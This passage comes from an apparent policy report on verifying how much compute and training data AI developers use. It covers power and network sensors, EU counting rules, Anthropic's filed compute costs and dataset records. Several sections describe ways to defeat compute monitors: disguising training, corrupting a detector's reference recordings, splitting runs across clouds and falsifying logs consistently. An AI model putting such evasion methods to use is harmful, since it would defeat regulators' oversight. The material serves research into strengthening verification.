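Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of about 5 percent in its chips' own power readings, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The second error, from converting power back into operations, is less certain. *EnergAIzer* (2026) predicts a chip's power from its workload with an error of 7 to 8 percent. If the reverse conversion were equally accurate and the two errors were independent, they would combine to about 9 percent, the most the worked example can tolerate. The conversion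 is probably less accurate than that, because EnergAIzer starts from a known workload, whereas the verifier must infer it.

The developer also controls the software that reports these readings. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that external meters are more accurate but hard to scale to large clusters. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip avoids this problem but could require redesigning thousands of servers.

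Most experiments with external sensors try to identify the type of work rather than its amount. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from those examples. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent for one disguise that the examples did not include, but an additional test raised it to at least 98 percent.

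In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that a developer might declare, in this case inference and idle time, and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike it. Kimpson therefore did not need to anticipate how a developer might disguise training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

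The detector depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left all idle time out of them, the detector was in alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Adding training to the recordings was more dangerous. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm level, the detector missed all the training in one test where training and inference ran side by side, and it gave no sign of a fault. It still flagged openly run training more than 99 percent of the time, so it would have passed a check that used such training. A developer that can influence the reference recordings can therefore corrupt a record that is supposed to be independent of the developer.

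Kimpson tested one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, but not a developer that adapts its disguise to the detector. The declared work also included no training. A leading developer trains models all the time, so a verifier would have to distinguish undeclared from declared training, which is likely to be much harder than distinguishing training from inference.

Two other papers come closer to a true reconciliation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that reads a whole facility's power 20 times a second, and sets up a statistical test of whether the facility ran only its declared workload. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) uses a power recording to derive a cautious upper limit on how much undeclared computing, of any type, could have taken place. It is still unclear how tight such a limit can be when the operator is trying to deceive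 the verifier.

**Network sensors.** Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, which a device on the cable could intercept and compare with the declared work. Engineers could add such devices to existing clusters, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Researchers still need a way to show from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

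A simpler option is to limit the network instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. The verifier would still not know exactly what each group was doing, but could treat the group's spare capacity as unusable for a large joint run. This design would need only minor changes to existing technology.

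The most direct method is for each chip to count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such reports could disclose the amount of computing and the layout of a cluster while keeping the model and data private. With the right security features, a chip could also prevent its owner from hiding a job by deleting its record.

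However, the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, and the developer has physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. It mentions a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip, so making the readings trustworthy could mean replacing millions of chips.

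For now, a verifier would do best to combine an inventory with cloud records and ordinary power meters. With these, the verifier could probably tell that a large cluster was busy when its owner had declared it idle, but could not reliably find a hidden run that used 3 percent of a busy cluster.

### What EU law counts

Measurement gives the total compute used, but only part of that total counts under the law. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, providers of general-purpose AI models should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

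| Counted toward 10²⁵ FLOP | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Training a parent model for distillation, or auxiliary models such as those that score answers |
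| | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |
| | Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. An operation counts the same in any number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic speeds up training without changing the legal total.

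Providers may estimate compute from the chips or the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. They must document their method and assumptions. A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

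The Commission allows a 30 percent margin partly because estimates can be forecasts made before training ends. That margin is understandable for a forecast but much too wide for a reconciliation. A provider that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The EU's code of practice asks for two significant figures, but with this margin the second may mean very little.

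A compute estimate based on GPU-hours depends on the assumed utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours, at an assumed peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, uses about 10²³ FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation, the same GPU-hours would give 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, and checking the hours against a log would not show which result was right.

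Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators obtain estimates by both methods and compare them, perhaps adding a third based on energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This comparison would catch a crude lie, but a factor of two in the worked example is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a hidden run well above the threshold. The provider would also supply all the figures, and a careful provider could falsify them consistently.

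The developer in the example would report 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission and could lawfully leave out recomputation, evaluations, many experiments and all the work its chips did for customers. A gap between the reported figure and the measured total is therefore not in itself suspicious. To reconcile the two, the developer would have to list each exclusion with its amount, much as a US company reconciles the profit in its accounts with the income on its tax return, but the guidelines do not require such a list.

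The list could be hard to prepare. Erben and colleagues note that utilisation readings cannot be divided between several processes sharing a chip, so they advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques. They also advise regulators to accept averages for a whole cluster, because at 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes and individual logs become unwieldy. An auditor cannot draw a sample from an average, so the developer would still need to keep the individual logs. It could deposit a hash of them so that an auditor could later test a selection.

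### What a balanced account can miss

Even when declared use matches total capacity, the account covers only the chips in the inventory. A developer might use others in another country or in a partner's name, the equivalent of an undisclosed bank account. A CFO could certify the computing that the company owns or rents, but this would not help a verifier find any other chips the developer uses.

Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be combined for one large run, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small sites too. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The cluster in the example has a tenth of that speed,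 so ten of them could have reached it together while each stayed below the limit. The order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs.

Developers can split a training run between cloud providers, just as they can split up their chips. A customer could train a model partly with one provider, save a checkpoint and continue with another, so that neither sees a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, in which criminals divide a large payment into small ones to avoid automatic reports. They recommend that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, since a high rate can reveal part of a large run before the total becomes suspicious.

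The same trick works across reporting periods. The example left a remainder of 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 90 days, too little for a run above the threshold. If the next 90 days leave the same remainder, the developer could have continued the same hidden run and reached 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who reconciles the accounts every quarter therefore has to carry the remainder forward, along with any uncertainty about it.

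Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a different problem. The verifier may see every operation and still get a misleading impression of the model. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the example writes 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a 20-billion-parameter model. Writing the data requires only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so it takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the smaller model takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The legal total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold, because the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into the larger model does not count. If the developer released only the smaller model, customers might get much of the larger model's ability in a model that the threshold does not cover.

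Models can also produce better answers by using more computing for each question. Training thresholds don't count this computing, and Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers. But it takes up chip time, so a developer has to declare it for the account to balance. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so it would have to process about 18 trillion tokens to account for the remaining 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers' records could confirm that number if they had paid for the tokens, but there would be no outside record to compare if the developer's own staff and AI agents had used them.

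## What audited accounts show about compute

Tokens used by a developer's own staff may leave no outside record, but the chips that process them usually do, because someone bills the developer for them. Accountants enter the bill in the ledger, and auditors test the entry. If a verifier could convert the billed amounts into chip-hours and then divide those among training runs, the financial audit would already cover much of what verification requires.

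### Anthropic's compute bill

A company must file a prospectus containing audited accounts with the SEC before selling shares to the US public. The AI developer Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It amended the document several times and listed on Nasdaq in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

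Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense on revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, puts the expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months.

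None of these figures is audited. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the audited years run from 2023 to 2025, and the third-quarter accounts are also unaudited. The latest audited compute expense is therefore for 2025. It was 160 percent of that year's revenue of $4.585 billion, or about $7.3 billion.

An auditor's tests of a compute expense check the amount billed, but not how the chips were used. The total also combines spending on different kinds of work. Anthropic publishes the ratio of its revenue to its compute expense, which fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra warns against reading this ratio as a profit margin on serving customers, because the expense includes other computing.

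Anthropic's other operating metrics measure sales, and a verifier could not use any of them to estimate how much compute a training run used. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. "Net revenue retention", which compares existing customers' current spending with their earlier spending, was about 900 percent. The company had also signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had not yet recorded.

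The rules on internal controls will apply to Anthropic only gradually. On the cover of its prospectus, it classified itself as a "non-accelerated filer", a category normally exempt from the auditor's attestation, and did not check the box for emerging growth companies. It was a non-accelerated filer mostly because it had not yet been public for a year. Under current rules, a newly listed company can leave both management's assessment of controls and the auditor's attestation out of its first annual report. Anthropic's size would require it to include both in its second, which would cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. If the SEC adopts its proposal of May 2026, the attestation might not be required for at least five years.

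### Why reports of its commitments differ

Anthropic also had to disclose what it has agreed to pay in future. In October it left the overall total blank, so outsiders calculated their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gave $637 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave roughly $800 billion. The table lists the amounts they could choose from and the two totals Anthropic published later.

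| Amount | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | 30 June |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not yet started | 30 June |
| About $245 billion | Minimum obligations from new or amended agreements | After 30 June |
| $125–150 billion | Estimated cost of more Google chips for 2028–2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments | October filing |
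| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases together | Amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Amendment of 10 November |

The first three rows add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories in the filing overlap, so the sum may count some contracts twice. Forlini's range is $417 billion of agreements plus the estimate for Google's chips. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of that year, which totaled only about $105 billion.

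The November total is higher partly because Anthropic signed more commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and its first amendment. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the latest total falls due within 12 months of 30 September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, so a large part of the total is for chips that nobody has designed yet and for the buildings and power to run them.

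Some commitments are also firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms for the three big cloud providers.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
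| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | It can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

Investors want to know about these minimums because Anthropic owes them even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). For a verifier, the minimums mean that the expense figure may overstate the compute used, because a developer that must pay for unused capacity will show an expense for idle chips.

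Suppliers publish a partial second record of the same commitments. Amazon reported a backlog of about $578 billion for its cloud business at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum commitment would be 19 percent of it. The backlog combines many customers' commitments, so an outsider can confirm only that it is large enough to include Anthropic's. Amazon's auditor could read the contract itself.

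### The SpaceX contract in two companies' filings

SpaceX, which owns large clusters of Nvidia chips, listed its shares in June 2026. In its prospectus, it disclosed that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two of these clusters, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The contract runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the investment firm InterCapital values it at up to $45 billion. Four months later, Anthropic reported deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

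Most or all of the $75.5 billion gap is probably due to a difference in dates. Forlini describes a series of deals from May to October, and SpaceX's prospectus could include only the early ones. Feeter Plumbing's late deposit caused the same kind of difference. An auditor could settle the question by sorting the contracts by signing date.

Even the $45 billion figure depends on what counts as a commitment. Either side can end the original contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may be obliged to pay only about three months' worth, or $3.75 billion. Two analysts could reasonably give figures for the same contract that differ by a factor of twelve.

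The two filings are strong evidence of the payments themselves. Both are in dollars, so nobody has to estimate a conversion. SpaceX was about to sell shares and would have gained from reporting more revenue, while Anthropic was also heading for a listing and would have gained from reporting less expense. Each company can be sued over false statements in its prospectus. Readers can compare only a monthly rate with a multi-year total, but either company's auditor could ask the other company to confirm each month's invoice.

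The interests of Anthropic's cloud providers are less clearly opposed to its own. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) from 2023 to 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, competitor, investor and customer of Anthropic. An investor gains when the company it has invested in appears to have low costs. However, Amazon would have to understate its own revenue to make Anthropic's bill look smaller, and Amazon's auditor tests that revenue. Amazon also has far more to lose than the trustee who confirmed Wirecard's accounts.

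Both records are limited because they cover only money. The writer Susan Hill reported that SpaceX did not disclose how many chips the $1.25 billion rents. The two companies' ledgers could match exactly without showing that number.

### From dollars to chip-hours

Anyone who knew the price could work out the quantity. A month has about 730 hours, so

chips running continuously = monthly payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × 730).

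At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1.25 billion buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 685,000 chips running continuously for a month. At $3.50, it buys 357 million chip-hours, or about 489,000 chips. Both prices are assumptions. Newer chips rent for more than older ones, and customers that commit to three years normally pay less than those that need capacity on short notice.

Estimating the compute used in a training run from this number involves three more unknowns. Some of the payment may be a fixed fee for networking, storage or reserved space rather than chip time. Some chips will sit idle because of faults, maintenance or gaps between jobs. Outsiders also have to guess how the remaining hours are split between research, final training runs and serving customers. The table applies two sets of invented but plausible assumptions to the same $1.25 billion.

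| Step | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Fixed fees | None | 10% of the payment |
| Chip-hours bought | 500 million | 321 million |
| Idle | 10% | 30% |
| Chip-hours used | 450 million | 225 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 30% | 5% |
| Chip-hours in final training runs | 135 million | 11 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of 12. Differences in price, fees and idle time account for a factor of two, and differences in the split between uses account for a factor of six. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier worked example, the estimates are 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier could confirm the undisputed point that one month's payment was enough for a run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not check a developer's statement about the size of any particular run.

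Spending is more useful for setting an upper limit on a small developer's compute. Chips of this type would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP even if they ran at full speed, which they never do. At a low price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $4 million. If a developer spent only $1 million on compute in total, and the auditor is satisfied that the figure is complete, the developer cannot have rented enough time on such chips for a run above the threshold. The total would also have to include the value of free cloud credits and borrowed chips, which don't show up as payments.

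Changes in spending are also a poor guide to changes in computing. Anthropic's compute expense rose by 77 percent between the second and third quarters. In its amended prospectus, the company said that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense was for capacity under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was twice the long-term price, and all of the second quarter's capacity was at the long-term price, the third quarter's computing would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices, only a third more than the second quarter's.

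Accounting rules can also change the reported expense. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases the equipment, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like equipment purchases and spread the cost over several years. Under US rules for finance leases, part of the cost appears as interest rather than as an operating expense. Two developers could therefore correctly report different compute expenses for running identical chips for the same number of hours.

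### The share that goes into final training runs

The split between uses is the largest unknown in the table, and few developers disclose it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is perhaps the most careful attempt to estimate part of this split. It compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed in their listing documents how much they had spent on computing for research and development (R&D). This spending covers experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and the final training runs for released models, but not serving customers.

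| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, total R&D spending comes from the listing documents. The cost of the final runs is Epoch's estimate, which Denain and Wu built up in four steps:

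1. They listed the models that each company released in a period starting and ending one quarter later than the spending, because developers pay for a model's computing some months before its release.
2. They took each model's training compute in FLOP from Epoch's database, and estimated a range where the developer had published too little.
3. They divided the FLOP by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation to get chip-hours.
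4. They multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00.

This is the dollars-to-chips calculation in reverse, and it has the same weaknesses. Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia H800 for most models and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. On that chip, a pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.2 million at 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.00. To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from the ranges. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The discrepancy matters because halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

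MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers only computing services from other companies and leaves out research on its own hardware.

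OpenAI's percentage has the weakest support, because Epoch estimated both the total and the part in earlier work, and neither figure comes from a company filing.

The percentages also measure spending, not computing work. Chips in research jobs sit idle more often, for example between experiments or after a crash. Suppose a developer spends 10 percent of its money on final runs at 40 percent utilisation and the rest on research at 20 percent. The final runs would then account for 18 percent of the FLOP, which is still a minority. The main finding would also hold despite quite large errors. MiniMax's final runs would need to have cost more than twice Epoch's estimate for their share to exceed half.

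A developer's published training compute therefore probably accounts for a small part of its computing bill. An auditor who confirms the bill learns little about the published figure, which could be half the true one without visibly changing the accounts. But the bill includes the failed and unreleased runs that developers leave out of their technical papers, and a verifier can use its total as an upper limit on all the declared runs combined.

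Accountants routinely divide a shared cost between purposes, such as the rent of a building that houses both a factory and an office. If a developer reports R&D computing separately from the cost of serving customers, an auditor has to test that classification and would ask for job logs and project codes. MiniMax and Z.ai produced a separate R&D figure even though they are a small fraction of the size of Anthropic, whose headline expense combines R&D with serving customers. Dividing R&D further, into final runs and everything else, would require the same logs and a rule for when an experiment becomes part of a final run.

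### Proposals for more operating disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to ask Anthropic for more information, partly because its filing will set a precedent for other developers that go public. They identify two gaps.

Their first complaint is that Anthropic discloses too little about its dealings with the companies that sell it computing, distribute its models and invest in it. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each or pays to each. By early November it had also not filed its contracts to buy computing from them, although SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends. These contracts would help a verifier if they state the quantities and types of chips as well as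 dollar amounts.

Anthropic also does not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much of that capacity it is using. Strauss and O'Reilly contrast this with oil and gas companies, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average production cost per barrel, all under common definitions. They want the same for AI developers, including a common definition of a token.

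They make this case for investors. They compare a developer to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full, so its profit depends on how many seats it fills and at what price. The same numbers would also help with compute accounting. Capacity delivered would replace the guess about price and fees in the table above, and capacity in use would replace the guess about idle time. Multiplying token volumes by 2 FLOP per active parameter would give a rough estimate of the compute used to serve customers, but this requires the size of each model, which leading developers seldom publish.

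Commercial secrecy is the most serious objection to disclosing detailed figures. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its cloud providers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use it to compete with the company. Disclosure would give some of that insight to every other rival. A sudden rise in the capacity in use could reveal that a large training run had begun, and competitors would learn from the cost per token how far they could cut prices before Anthropic lost money.

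The objection is weaker for some figures than for others. Each supplier already knows how much capacity it has delivered, so from one published total for all suppliers it could learn only the others' combined share. Delaying publication by six months or a year would protect most information about current training. SEC rules also let companies redact terms in a filed contract if the terms are immaterial and the company keeps them confidential. Verification does not require publishing the figures, since an auditor could test them in detail in confidence and publish only a conclusion. That would not satisfy Strauss and O'Reilly, because the investors they have in mind want to compare companies.

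Cost is a weaker objection than secrecy, at least for counting tokens. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on customers' usage, according to Sacra, and most usage-based sales are billed by the token. The billing system must therefore already contain the token volumes, and an auditor of the revenue has to examine that system anyway.

A common definition would be harder to agree on because a token, unlike a barrel of oil, is a different amount at different companies. Tokens from one company also differ in price. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so its average revenue per token would change if customers switched models, even if it served the same amount of text.

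Chip-hours, reported separately for each type of chip, would be a better unit for verification. They are closer to what the hardware did, they do not depend on how each developer defines its terms, and cloud providers already count them for billing. If a developer disclosed the chip-hours its suppliers delivered, an auditor could check them against the suppliers' records. The auditor would still rely on the developer's own logs for how many hours it used and how it divided them between research, training and customers.

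Chip-hours disclosed in an annual report would initially fall outside the audited accounts, as performance indicators such as an oil company's production figures generally do. To give them the same level of assurance as the compute expense, the SEC would have to require the auditor to test them, or the developer would have to pay for a separate assurance engagement.

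## Training data records

Suppliers bill a developer for chip-hours, but most training text is copied from the web without an invoice, so the developer has to build the record of its data largely by itself. The nearest equivalent in ordinary bookkeeping is probably a factory's stock record, which starts with the materials received, subtracts what was thrown away and ends with what was used.

### A dataset as stock

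Suppose a developer collects 30 trillion tokens of text to train the 200-billion-parameter model from the compute example.

| Step | Change (trillion tokens) | Balance (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text collected | +30 | 30 |
| Duplicates removed | −16 | 14 |
| Poor or unsafe text filtered out | −5 | 9 |
| Synthetic text added | +2 | 11 |
| Text repeated during training | +4 | 15 |

The model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which only 11 trillion are distinct. A press release could give the dataset's size as 30, 11 or 15 trillion tokens without being false, so a checker first has to find out which line of the table the figure refers to.

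An auditor can test most of these lines. Software can count every token in the final files, whereas an auditor usually can't count every item in a warehouse. If the developer kept the rejected text, the auditor can also rerun the programs that removed it and check whether they remove the same amounts. The order of the steps affects these amounts because a lot of duplicated text is also poor. If the filter had run first, it might have removed 12 trillion tokens and left only 9 trillion duplicate tokens for deduplication to remove, with the same 9 trillion tokens in the final files.

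However, nothing outside the company confirms the opening figure of 30 trillion. A delivery of steel to a factory reduces the supplier's stock by the same amount, but copying a web page leaves the original in place. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to base verification on chips instead.

A developer that wants to hide a source of 1 trillion tokens can subtract 1 trillion from every balance in the table, and the totals will still add up. It could also leave the totals unchanged and record the source as ordinary web pages. Mislabeling is probably harder to detect, because an auditor who counts the files will get the expected number.

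A website's server normally logs each visit by a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically), so the publisher has its own record of what the crawler took. An auditor could compare the logs of a sample of publishers with the developer's list, but this works only if the crawler identifies itself. Developers also get web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web and lets anyone download the result. The publisher's log then shows a visit from Common Crawl, but not who used the copy.

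Tokens are also an awkward unit for a stock record. Companies split text into tokens differently, and tokens in the same dataset can differ greatly in value. A trillion tokens of advertising may matter less than a billion tokens of medical textbooks, so an auditor cannot set materiality as a percentage of the total token count.

The origin of training data can also be unclear. If a blog quotes a page of a novel, the developer could record either the blog or the novel as the source. If a model trained on the novel writes text in the same style, it is hard to say whether the novel is a source of that text. An auditor would need rules for such cases before deciding whether a list of sources is complete.

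### The cross-check with compute

The company has one strong internal check on the token count, because the count is also used to estimate training compute. By the earlier formula, training this model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer hides 2 trillion tokens and reports 13 trillion, the formula gives only 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about nine days to perform the missing 0.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 30 percent utilisation not counting repeated operations. That is 2.2 million chip-hours, or about $4.4 million if a cloud provider charged $2 per chip-hour. The training program's log contains another count of the tokens, since the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step should equal the total. For example, one million steps of 15 million tokens each make 15 trillion tokens. A developer that falsifies the token count therefore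 also has to falsify the step log and the compute record to match.

The easiest way for a developer to under-report its training tokens would be to report the true chip-hours but claim a utilisation of 26 percent instead of 30, since both figures are believable. To rule this out, a verifier could replay a short stretch of the run, measure how many tokens the chips process per second, and multiply that rate by the logged hours to estimate the total.

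Auditors can check synthetic text in a similar way because generating it takes compute. If the same model wrote the 2 trillion synthetic tokens, generating them took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of the compute used in training. An auditor should be able to find the jobs that produced them.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can also use a dataset's size to estimate how much compute a training run used. This gives a developer that keeps its compute secret a reason to keep its token count secret too.

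The main limit of the cross-check is that it tests the amount of text, not its content. Half a million books of 100,000 tokens each contain 50 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the 15 trillion. An omission of that size is much too small to detect in the compute record with current measurements. If the developer lists 50 billion tokens of web pages in place of the books, the compute record does not change. The check is therefore good at detecting a large error in the total but almost useless for detecting copyrighted books, private messages or benchmark questions.

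### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use.

| Type of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one (over 3 percent of the public data of its kind) and a general description of the rest |
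| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped web pages | Names of the crawlers, dates, a description of the content, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its services |
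| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For the size of the text data, providers choose between three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The developer in the example would tick the last box, even with ten times as much data. The form asks for the size before training, which excludes repeated text, so the relevant figure would be 11 trillion tokens, not the 15 trillion needed for the compute estimate. Providers may give a more precise figure, but the ranges alone are not enough for the cross-check. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges.

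Providers have to disclose the least about licensed data, although its contracts and payments make it the easiest data for an auditor to check. The Commission's reason is that the rightsholders signed the contracts and so already know about them. This makes sense if the summary is mainly for rightsholders, but it gives little information to anyone checking whether the list of sources is complete.

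The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office will not check whether a model trained on particular works. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

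California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires similar disclosures but has weaker enforcement. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues trace how lobbying weakened the bill. Legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range.

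The law does not assign enforcement to any agency. California's attorney general can sue under the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalties.

Shen and colleagues also note that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law, because an honest disclosure could help rightsholders win a much larger copyright claim. Companies face the same incentive in financial reporting, where they would often rather not mention a lawsuit they expect to lose. But an auditor looks for the missing liability, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks prison. Neither data law creates a comparable role for an auditor or a signatory.

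### How developers have complied

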